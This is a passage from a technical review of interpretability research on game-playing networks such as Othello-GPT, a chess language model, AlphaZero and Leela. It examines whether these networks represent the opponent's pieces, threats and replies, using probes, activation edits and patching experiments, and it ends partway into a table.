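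Nanda and colleagues tried such edits on 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Adding the right direction reduced this to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues, who had adjusted the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe gave the desired reading. When Nanda and colleagues erased a disc, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports nearly perfect edits with linear probes.

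According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), mainstream theories require a representation to carry information about a feature, affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. The probes show that the labels carry information, and the edits show that they affect the choice of moves. The labels can also be wrong, because an edited network predicts moves for a board that does not exist. It is therefore reasonable to say that Othello-GPT represents which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent.

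### Smaller networks and single neurons

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers and found the same code even in the smallest. With one layer and one attention head, about 95% of predicted moves were legal, and linear probes were about as accurate on the first layer as they were on the first layer of larger networks. But editing the labels did not change a one-layer network's predictions as expected, so the network apparently did not use them. In a network with four layers and one head, the edits worked. In the eight-layer network, they worked best in the middle layers and early in the game, and failed in the last two layers, where the probes were close to their most accurate. These comparisons averaged over only 50 games, but they suggest that in similar experiments on chess networks, the layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where the network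 uses the information.

Some neurons in the later layers combine the labels into rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, predicted each neuron's activity with a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move.

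Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. Excluding the 16 central squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The effect is specific to the pattern, though in most positions the network still found the move by other means. The trees received only role-relative labels, so their success does not show that colour-based rules would have fitted worse.

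Singh and colleagues also checked whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. They removed the directions their probes had found and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they take as chance for three labels. Jiang's finding that new probes often recover a deleted fact does not seem to apply here.

### Do all the squares share one code?

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. It does not require "mine" on D4 to have anything in common with "mine" on H8. In May 2026, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether squares and labels combine in a common structure. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label, and all the squares share the same three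 label vectors. A matrix B, which the probe computes from the activations, connects the two:

score(square, label) = rᵀ B f

The probe chooses the label with the highest score for each square. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, it was 99% accurate. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Compressing the ordinary probe to about the same size, without this structure, reduced its accuracy to 85%. One of the two label dimensions mainly separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the mover's discs from the opponent's. Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once.

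How much this proves depends on the size of the square vectors. With 64 numbers per square, the shared probe can reproduce any set of ordinary linear probes, so its success would not be evidence of sharing. The smaller version, with 52 numbers per square, does provide some evidence, but it is limited because 52 is not much less than 64. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores squares and labels as separate parts.

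If the code has this form, exchanging the roles is easy. Suppose the label vectors are (1, 1) for "mine", (1, −1) for "yours" and (−2, 0) for "empty". Reversing the sign of B's second column then swaps the scores for "mine" and "yours" on every square and leaves the score for "empty" unchanged. This would be a simple version of the exchange R that the mirror account needs.

A researcher could apply this exchange to the whole board and check whether the network then predicts the opponent's legal moves. If it did, the network could use the same computation to find either side's legal moves. That result would also fit the board-only account, because finding the opponent's legal moves doesn't require predicting which one the opponent will choose.

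### A language model that plays chess

Chess is a harder case, because the two sides' pawns move in opposite directions and the players in human games differ in strength. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks read the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character. 99.8% of the larger network's moves are legal.

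Karvonen trained one set of linear probes on White's turns and another on Black's. The best set correctly identified the piece, or its absence, on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for probes on an untrained network. Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), reports that a probe trained on both sides' turns with colour labels reached only 86%. Karvonen concludes that the network represents the board in terms of "my" and "their" pieces, and guesses that it learned one "program" for choosing moves and reuses it for both players.

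The evidence that networks label pieces as "mine" or "yours" is weaker for chess than for Othello. On White's turns, "white" and "mine" mean the same thing, so separate probes for White's and Black's turns would succeed even if the network used an unrelated code for each. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same probe on both sides' turns. A single program for both players would also have to turn the board around, since White's pawns advance up it and Black's down, and Karvonen's probes do not test for that.

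In the 8-layer network, the probes were slightly more accurate for the mover's pieces than for the opponent's, across all piece types, perhaps because one of the mover's pieces always moves next. Karvonen also edited the network's activations to delete the piece it was about to move. In the larger network, this raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. These edits removed only the mover's pieces, so they do not show how the network uses the opponent's.

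Unlike Othello-GPT, the chess network also represents how skilled the players are. Lichess gives every player an Elo rating, which measures playing strength. Using activations from between turns 25 and 35, a linear probe classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a skill direction. The table shows how adding or subtracting this direction changed the larger network's score against the weakest level of Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win.

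| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After random opening moves, the probe classified 99.4% of games as played by weak players. The network seems to predict more poor moves after seeing poor ones, and to play worse as a result. Adding the skill direction restores much of its playing strength.

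This is information about how people choose moves, which a list of pieces and legal moves does not contain, but it does not yet show that the network models the opponent separately. The probe predicted only White's rating, and players on Lichess usually meet others of similar strength, so it may have detected the general standard of play. Karvonen also added the skill direction at both players' moves throughout the game. Games between a strong player and a weak one would let a researcher test whether the network keeps two different skill estimates and assigns each to the right player.

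### A role that changes hands

In Othello-GPT, "mine" refers to whoever moves next, so the players swap the roles of mover and opponent after each move. To store information about a particular player, the network would have to track that player through these swaps. For example, if it represented Black as careless, it would have to treat this as a fact about the opponent on White's turns and about the mover on Black's. The disc labels do not show that Othello-GPT tracks either player in this way.

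The evidence may not even show that the network labels pieces by whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues assigned the labels by whether the move number was odd or even. A player with no legal move in Othello has to pass, and because Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no entry for a pass, the odd or even count then stops matching the side to move. Passes are most common late in the game, where the probes also become less accurate, although Nanda and colleagues suggest other explanations for that. Testing the probes on games with a pass could show whether the network tracks the turn or only the count.

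Representing the opponent's choices would also not have helped Othello-GPT predict its training games. Both sides moved at random, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Results from Othello-GPT therefore cannot distinguish between the board-only account and the mirror account. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games by tournament players, whose moves do reflect choices, but probes recovered its board less accurately, with nonlinear probes wrong on at least 9.4% of squares.

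One of Karvonen's other training sets might suit a test of the separate-opponent account. In its 5 million games, Stockfish always played White at full strength, while Black's strength varied from game to game. Colour therefore identifies a lasting difference between the players, and a network could improve its predictions by estimating only Black's strength. Karvonen found that the network trained on these games tracks the board just as well, but did not report a result for player skill.

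## Do AlphaZero and Leela encode the opponent's threats and possible moves?

The input to AlphaZero and Leela shows which side each piece belongs to, but the networks have to learn what the pieces can do. For example, the input shows that Black has a rook on d8, but not that this rook could give checkmate on d1. Several studies have looked inside game-playing networks for facts like this about both the opponent's side and the network's own.

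### Checkmate threats in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, released their study of AlphaZero in November 2021 and published it in a journal a year later. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) counts the study among the first attempts to find out what a chess network represents. AlphaZero was a suitable subject because it was trained without human games, so it could not have learned human concepts by imitation.

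McGrath and colleagues defined each concept as a function that computes a value from a position. They took some functions from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and added others of their own. They applied the functions to positions from human games and trained a separate probe for each concept on each of AlphaZero's 20 main layers. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at many points in training, which shows where in the network and when in training a concept becomes readable.

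For a yes-or-no concept, the probe's weights w and constant b minimise

(σ(w · z + b) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

with the first term summed over the training positions. Here z stands for the activations, c is 1 if the concept is true of the position and 0 if it is not, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The term ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' sizes, keeps the probe sparse. The probe's score is twice its accuracy minus 1, so guessing between two equally common answers scores 0, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

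The concept most directly about the opponent is a checkmate threat, which is true when the opponent could give checkmate in one move "if the turn was passed to the opponent". The label therefore describes the position after the turn is passed, while the activations come from the position with the original player to move.

Suppose White is to move and has a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a rook on d8 with a clear path down the board. If it were Black's turn, the rook would give checkmate on d1. But if White also has a rook on a1 with nothing between it and d1, White could capture the black rook there, so there is no threat. Whether Black threatens mate depends on pieces that are far apart, and on White's possible replies as well as Black's possible moves.

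McGrath and colleagues found that the probe for this concept becomes more accurate in later layers. They infer that AlphaZero models its opponent's possible moves as well as its own.

Part of the rise may occur only because information takes several layers to cross the board. Each main layer contains two convolutions, which combine the numbers on each square with those on the squares next to it, so information about a rook on d8 takes about four layers to reach d1. Improvement beyond that point suggests that the network is computing something about the pieces, such as whether the king can escape.

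The probe could also be relying on the network's evaluation of the position. A player who faces checkmate is more likely to be losing, so a probe given only the value for the side to move would get some answers right. The controls with raw input and random numbers do not rule this out. A better control would be to train a probe on the network's value alone, or to test the existing probe on positions where the player to move is winning despite the threat.

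### Threats to both queens

Many of the concepts McGrath and colleagues used come in pairs, one for the player to move and one for the opponent. For example, one concept is whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, and its counterpart is whether the opponent can capture the player's. These pairs avoid the problem with Stockfish's combined scores because each side has its own label. McGrath and colleagues published the results for the pairs as plots, without a table of scores.

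DeepMind has not released the AlphaZero network, so *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) repeated the experiment on Leela networks with the same architecture. It used 12 versions from different stages of training and nine sets of labels, one of them random as a control. The results closely resembled those for AlphaZero. The network first learned to encode whether the player to move was in check, and soon afterwards threats to both queens.

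The similar timing could mean that the network has one routine for finding threats and applies it to both sides, or that it has two routines that develop together because they are equally useful. Training a probe on threats to one queen and testing it on threats to the other, with the roles swapped, could distinguish between these possibilities.

The evidence on checkmate is harder to use because it is unclear whose threat the concept covers. Hammersborg and Strümke's list of concepts defines a mate threat as "Checkmate is available", which suggests a move for the player whose turn it is, but the caption to their results describes a threat by the opponent. Their earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), has the same problem. It studies agents trained through self-play on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. One passage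 treats the concept as the agent's own mating attack, and a caption treats it as the opponent's.

On the 6 × 6 board, probes could partly detect mate threats and material advantage before the network had any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input past some of its layers. This affects how to read the AlphaZero study, because a trained network's probe score is informative only when compared with the score from the same network before training.

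The 4 × 5 agent drew almost all its games, which is the correct result on that board. But its activations only weakly encoded whether it was in check, the most direct threat an opponent can make. This suggests that a network can respond well to a threat even when a linear probe barely detects it.

### Possible captures and chosen captures

Players do not always want to capture a queen when they can. Suppose White has a queen on d5 and a rook on e1, while Black has a rook on d8 and a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. If it were Black's turn, the black rook could capture the queen, but it would then no longer guard e8, where White's rook could give checkmate.

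The concept "the opponent can capture the queen" is true both in this position and in positions where the capture wins the game. An accurate probe for this concept detects one of Black's possible moves. All three accounts predict that the network represents such moves, and the board-only account requires nothing more than that.

Checkmate threats have a different limitation. A competent player who can give checkmate almost always does, so what Black can do and what Black would choose are nearly the same. The probe would therefore succeed whether the network had only checked Black's possible moves against the rules (the board-only account) or had worked out what it would play in Black's place (the mirror account).

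A small change to the queen-capture labels could separate the two accounts. A researcher would keep only positions in which the opponent could capture the queen if it were their turn, and run the network on each position with the opponent to move. The new label would record whether the policy head ranks the capture first. A probe trained on activations from the original positions would have to predict the policy head's choice, because the capture is possible in every example. The probe would also have to outperform a predictor based on simple facts about the board, such as whether another piece protects the queen.

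### Patterns found without labels

McGrath and colleagues also searched AlphaZero's activations without choosing concepts in advance. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table Z as the product of two smaller ones:

Z ≈ ΩF, with no negative entries in Ω or F

Each row of Z holds the 256 activations for one square in one position. F contains a small number of recurring patterns, and Ω gives the strength of each pattern on each square. Researchers interpret a pattern by displaying its strength on the board.

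One pattern tracked the diagonal moves available to the player whose turn it was, and another tracked the opponent's. A third increased with the number of opposing pieces that could move to a square. Players make similar counts before an exchange. If Black attacks a pawn with two pieces and White defends it with one, Black can often win the pawn.

These results are in one way stronger than the probes, because the method found the opponent's moves without anyone specifying them in advance. The count also combines information about several pieces into a fact that none of the input planes contains. But it still describes where the pieces can go, and it would be the same for a player who never noticed the undefended pawn.

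Finding separate patterns for the two sides is limited evidence that the network represents them separately. The factorisation cannot use negative numbers, so it cannot represent the opponent's moves as the reverse of the player's. Even if a network encoded "own moves minus opponent's moves" along a single direction, the factorisation would have to describe the two ends of that direction with different patterns.

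### A network that never predicts a move

McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero can recognise tactics because it learns to evaluate positions and choose moves at the same time. If so, it might recognise the opponent's threats using the same knowledge it uses to choose its own moves, which would fit the mirror account. Stockfish offers a comparison because its neural network evaluates positions but has no policy head.

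Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared this network with Stockfish's earlier hand-written evaluation. They selected positions where the two differed on which side had a clear advantage and examined them by hand. The network often evaluated forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote more accurately. It detected these threats without a search, while the older evaluation would have needed to look several moves ahead. A network can therefore detect an opponent's threat without having learned to predict either player's moves.

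Their probes provide less evidence about the opponent. Most of the main concepts, including threats and king safety, combine the two sides into one score. Some simpler concepts separate the sides, such as doubled pawns (two on the same file), and the network's evaluation favoured positions in which the opponent had them. But doubled pawns are a feature of the board and are unrelated to how the opponent chooses moves.

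The study also shows why a low probe score can mislead. A weighted sum of the hand-written concepts explained less than half the variation in the network's evaluations. King safety contributed 0.086 to explaining the older evaluation but only 0.019 to explaining the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network agreed poorly with the older evaluation because it had learned a better way to evaluate attacks on the king. A probe for the opponent's threats could fail on AlphaZero for the same reason if the researcher defines threats more crudely than the network represents them.

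### From recognising a pattern to using it

The experiments on AlphaZero show what information a probe can read from the network, but not whether the network uses that information to choose moves. Lovering and colleagues tested both in the connection game Hex. They examined 21 versions of an AlphaZero-type network, taken from different stages of its training on a 9 × 9 board.

They chose nine patterns that Hex players learn to recognise. The simplest is the bridge, in which either of two empty cells would connect two pieces of the same colour. If White fills one of the cells between two black pieces, Black can connect them by filling the other. A player who understands the bridge knows how to answer each of the opponent's attempts to cut it.

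Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for the probes for each pattern. Boards without the pattern had the same numbers of pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered. The probes detected the patterns well, even after subtracting the accuracy that similar probes reached on scrambled boards. They did best in the final layers when the pattern was enough to win immediately, and in the middle layers when it was useful only later.

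The behavioural tests used 100 boards for each pattern. On a bridge board, White fills one of the two cells, and Black loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can no longer affect the result whoever fills them. It wasted a move on a dead cell in about a quarter of those tests, perhaps because doing so did not change the outcome.

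Behaviour improved before the probe results did, and the search passed the tests before the policy head did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search first finds a good reply and the network then learns to imitate it. During the search, the same network proposes moves for both sides, so the agent's knowledge of White's attempts would come from playing White's part. But the trained network may not repeat that process. It could have learned only that when White fills one cell of a bridge, Black should fill the other.

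The tests also don't show whether the agent anticipates White's attempt, because White has already made it by the time the agent responds. A better test would use boards on which no one has touched the bridge and Black has one urgent move elsewhere. Black could safely make that move only if it did not need to use a turn to complete the bridge.

Lovering and colleagues point out that one general rule, "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain", could explain success on all the patterns. They also did not test whether an error in the network's representation of a pattern leads to an error in play, which would require changing the activations.

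### Own and opposing features in Leela

In April 2026, Lin, Jin and colleagues made such changes in a Leela network called BT4 (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*). BT4 has 15 layers, and they studied its policy head without search. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and another part that processes each square separately. They trained a sparse approximation of each part on 800 million squares from Lichess games. Each approximation has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square.

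These approximations lose some information, but they explained more than 60% of the variation in every part's output. They were least accurate for attention in the middle layers. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing. Ratings averaged 4.15 out of 5 for features of the parts that process single squares, 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for individual neurons.

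Lin and colleagues then wrote rules describing what some of the features seemed to mark, and compared each rule with the squares where its feature was active. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active. The table shows some of the results, with layers numbered from 0 to 14.

| What the feature appears to mark | Layer | Precision | Recall |
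|---|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Opposing knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Opposing piece that an own pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square an own bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square an opposing rook defends along its rank | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square where an opposing rook or queen could soon give check | 8 | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
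| Square where an own queen or rook could give mate | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The printed rule for the rook feature mentions a knight, apparently by mistake. The features for single pieces add little, since the input already contains that information. The features for defended squares, checks and mating threats show that the network computes what the opponent's pieces can do.

The last two rows do not show that Leela represents its own mating chances more fully than the opponent's. The rule for the opposing queen requires a real threat of mate in one, but the rule for Leela's own queen or rook accepts any square from which it could give check. Lin and colleagues attribute many of the low recall figures to the network splitting concepts among several narrower features. Another of their examples is consistent with this explanation, since a different feature in layer 1 responds to mating threats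 by the opposing queen.

A precision of 67% means that about a third of the marked squares did not meet the rule. Some of these may be weak activations counted as errors, although Lin and colleagues ignored any below a tenth of the feature's maximum. The feature may also respond to arrangements that usually mean danger, even when an escape is still open. It is in the network's second layer, so there are few earlier steps in which the network could do a long calculation.

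As with the factorisation of AlphaZero's activations, the method tends to produce separate features for the two sides. It keeps only the 30 largest activations on each square, so a single direction for "own threat minus opposing threat" would probably appear as two features. A researcher could compare the directions of the two features. If they were nearly opposite, the network would be storing a difference between the sides. Lin and colleagues compared the directions of three features for the player's own bishop, taken from different layers, and found similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

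### A rook that does not defend h7

In the main example from Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 cannot recapture because Black's own knight on g7 blocks it.

BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, but in this position it gives the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The feature for squares that an opposing rook defends is active on g7 but not on h7, which is correct.

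Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn. The probability of the checkmate fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. A feature that marks the knight as blocking the rook's protection became inactive on h7, and a feature for checkmate by the player's own queen became 31.5% weaker. The network therefore used information about Black's possible recapture to judge White's move.

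On White's side of the same attack, stopping three attention features from carrying information from the bishop's square to h7 lowered the probability of the checkmate to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution, which is a stronger intervention, lowered it to 0.7%. Both sides' pieces affect the decision, but the sizes of these effects don't show which side matters more, because the interventions differed in strength. Copying an unrelated feature of the same size onto h7 would be a useful control.

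The opponent also helps explain why the network did not give the checkmate a higher probability. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn from g2, far from the attack, the probability rose to 91.7%. It rose to 90.6% when they left the pawn on the board but deleted the feature that detects it. After that deletion, a feature for possible checks by an opposing rook or queen disappeared from g2 and became active on g7.

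Lin and colleagues think the network gives too much weight to defence in this position. When they copied the activation for a possible check from g2 to g7 on the original board, the probability of the pawn capture fell slightly, from 35.78% to 32.58%. The check feature therefore explains only part of the network's preference for that move.

Checkmate ends the game, so a player calculating move by move would not count White's pawn on g2 or Black's future checks against it. The pawn's large effect suggests that the network also uses threats as general signs of danger, apart from any particular sequence of moves. This is only one position, and Lin and colleagues chose it to show a weakness.

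### How close the evidence comes to a chosen reply

In two of their other examples, the network responds to a mating threat. In one, Black's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and the network brings a knight to defend the square. In the other, it plays a queen check that also prevents Black from giving mate on the next move, and a feature for the opposing queen's mating threats contributes to that choice. As with the checkmate probes, these cases cannot show whether the network represents Black's best move or just a move Black could make.

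Lin and colleagues also examined the knight puzzle from Jenner and colleagues' study of look-ahead. They found some features that represent Black's h7 pawn covering g6, where White offers the knight, and others that represent White's later rook attack on h4. The pawn features fit the board-only account and do not by themselves show that the network expects the capture.

Another example is closer to a prediction of Black's choice. White's only good move is to sacrifice a knight on e5, and BT4 gives that move the highest probability, 42.7%. Lin and colleagues report that the network takes into account plausible replies, such as moving Black's queen to e7. If the network gives that reply more weight than Black's other legal moves, the board-only account is incomplete.

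A researcher could also test the mirror account by comparing, over many positions, the replies represented before White's move with those the policy head prefers once it is Black's turn. One example labeled by human readers cannot show whether the two sets of replies agree.

The results so far show that AlphaZero-type networks compute many of the opponent's options, and that at least one Leela network uses them to choose its own moves. This is good evidence against the idea that such a network has only a single evaluation, whose sign it reverses for the opponent. The results do not show that the networks represent an opponent with its own way of choosing moves, which the separate-opponent account requires.

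In one experiment, a network may have learned how players in general arrange their pieces, rather than the habits of a particular opponent. Hammersborg and Strümke trained a copy of a chess network together with a second network that hid pieces the copy did not need. In a simple mate-in-one puzzle, this method gave the opposing king little importance, even though it was the piece to be mated. The king's importance increased when they moved it to a more unusual square. They suggest that the copy could guess where the king was, because castled kings and rooks often stand in the same places. They also warn that the method may lead the network to encode positions in artificial ways.

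No feature in Lin and colleagues' published list describes an opponent's skill or habits, but this is only weak evidence that the network lacks such features. Lin and colleagues interpreted features by looking at the squares where they were most active, which works well for a threatened queen or a defended pawn. An estimate of a player's strength would apply to the whole board rather than to particular squares, so it could be among the features they were unable to interpret. A researcher could use Lichess ratings to check whether any feature tracks the opponent's strength when the board alone doesn't reveal it, provided that the network also receives the earlier moves.

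## Does Leela treat the opponent's reply like its own future moves?

In the winning line of the knight puzzle, White moves the knight to g6, the opponent replies with a pawn capture, and White follows up with the rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network, without search, represents the later moves of such lines before it chooses the first. They found strong evidence that it represents its own follow-up, but no comparable effect for the opponent's reply.

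The network may not need to represent the opponent's choice, or may represent it in another form. The difference could also come from how Jenner and colleagues selected their puzzles.

### Puzzles that a weaker network cannot solve

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated from people's games. At each of the player's turns only one move keeps the advantage, and the database lists the best line for both sides. Many of these puzzles are easy to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. To find harder ones, Jenner and colleagues used a small Leela network with 390,000 parameters, compared with 109 million in the one they were studying. They kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

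- The small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The large network gave each of them at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The condition on the reply makes the follow-up predictable, since it would otherwise depend on what the opponent chose. It also means every reply in the set is easy to find.

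For each puzzle they then needed an altered position to use in patching. They tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square, which typically gave a few hundred candidates. They measured the effect of each change in log odds, which for a move with probability p are

log(p / (1 − p))

A change qualified if it lowered the large network's probability for the right move to below 10% and lowered the small network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, because these often just create a more attractive move elsewhere. From the rest, they chose the change that least affected the small network's move probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the chosen change is on h6, a square on the file where the rook gives checkmate.

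### The square of the follow-up

The policy head scores a move from the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store each future move on the squares that move uses. To test this, they patched the activations of one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

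In the early layers, the altered square had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, the landing square of the follow-up stood out. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move dominated, because the policy head reads the move from there. In the knight puzzle, the most important square changes from h6 to h4 and then to g6. Patching the follow-up's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded these three squares and took the strongest effect among the remaining 61 in each puzzle. It averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

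The knight puzzle cannot show a separate effect for the reply, because Black captures on g6, where the knight has just landed. The first move and the reply share a landing square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, because sacrifices are hard for the small network and filtering for difficulty therefore selects more of them. Jenner and colleagues separately examined the roughly 3,800 puzzles in which the reply lands on a different square, and still found no special role for that square. However, the effects of the follow-up were also weaker in these puzzles, so the test is only possible where the signs of look-ahead are faintest.

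### From the follow-up back to the first move

If the network bases its choice of the knight move to g6 on the rook move to h4, information has to travel from h4 to g6. Each attention head assigns each of the 4,096 pairs of squares a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn, and patching L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest effect.

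In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight alone to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

This result reverses in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move. There, removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the single one. L12H12's role in carrying information about the network's own follow-up therefore depends on where the opponent replies, and the head seems to work mainly in lines where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

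Jenner and colleagues also found heads that follow the way a particular piece moves, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In longer puzzles, they took the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up and blocked them from carrying information away from the square where that piece lands. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, which suggests that the network computes what its piece will do once it arrives. They reported no equivalent experiment for the piece that makes the reply.

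They also trained a probe with the same structure as an attention head. It gives every square y the score

score(y) = (U z(y)) · (V z(first))

where z(y) stands for the activations on that square, z(first) for those on the first move's landing square, and U and V for matrices that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is the predicted landing square of the follow-up. After layer 12 the probe was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a copy of Leela with random weights. Jenner and colleagues did not report such a probe for the reply. On their puzzles it would mean little, since always naming the first move's own square would be right 83% of the time.

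### Why patching may miss the reply

Jenner and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the missing effect. One is that the reply is usually obvious in their puzzles. Patching can reveal only information that differs between the two positions. A piece on h6 could block the rook's checkmate, but Black's pawn could still capture on g6. If the network represents that capture in both runs, exchanging one representation for the other changes nothing. This is likely because the selection of altered positions favours changes that barely affect the small network's output, and that network already finds the reply.

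The other reason is that suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. If a patch erases Black's best defence from the activations, White's first move looks at least as good as before, so its log odds should not fall. Erasing a reply that refutes a tempting first move should make that move more likely, but this effect cannot appear in puzzles where the first move wins against every reply.

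### Five and seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Diogo Cruz, extends the experiments to lines of five and seven moves, counting both players' moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares the pieces land on. In the set labelled 112, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the follow-up lands elsewhere. In set 123, all three moves land on different squares. In set 122, the follow-up lands on the same square as the reply, usually to recapture.

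Patching the landing square of the player's fifth move had a noticeable effect in most sets, but patching that of the seventh had only a small one. The opponent's second and fourth moves had no significant direct effect in any set where they had a square of their own. This was true even in the seven-move puzzles, for which Cruz dropped the requirement that the small network find the reply, so that requirement can't fully explain the missing effect. However, nothing in this set ensured that the replies were hard.

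The player's own moves do not always show an effect either. Patching the follow-up move's square had the largest effect in set 112, a smaller one in 123 and the smallest in 122. The order was the same for the fifth move, where the effect was smallest when the move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. Recaptures are often obvious, so these results fit the explanation that patching misses obvious moves by either player.

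Probes gave a different result for the opponent's moves. On puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, Cruz's probes could read both sides' landing squares with high accuracy, generally best after layer 13. Accuracy fell for moves further in the future, except that the opponent's fourth move was harder to read than the player's fifth. Cruz published these accuracies as a plot, without a table.

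Cruz suggests that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The choice of puzzles could explain the difference more simply. Lichess guarantees a single winning move at each of the player's turns, but the losing side may have several equally bad defences, and no probe could reliably predict which of them the database lists. Cruz's filter for this set required an obvious reply at the second move but not at the fourth. Repeating the comparison on puzzles with only one reasonable fourth move would show how much of the difference remains.

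Probes on a network with random weights were notably more accurate for the first two moves than for later ones, so part of the accuracy for the opponent's reply comes from the position itself. The gap between the trained and random networks is therefore a better measure than the accuracy alone. Even if that gap is large, the patching results provide no evidence that the network uses this information about the reply.

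Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela did not clearly favor one of two first moves. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely, so the network seems to compare lines by its own later moves. To keep the lines simple, Cruz required Leela to give the reply in each a probability of at least 70%. An experiment with one first move and two plausible replies would test whether the network also compares the opponent's options.

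Cruz acknowledges that these methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, a network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4 and nothing can block the file. The activations on h4 would then affect whether it chose the sacrifice, even if it never computed that Black would capture the knight.

### Wins that Leela finds and rejects

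Calculation may also influence the final move less than these experiments suggest. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read a policy from each of Leela's layers by switching off the contributions of all later layers. They found many puzzles in which the right move was the top choice in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They compared these "forgotten puzzles" with puzzles Leela solves that passed a similar filter.

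| Measure | Solved | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
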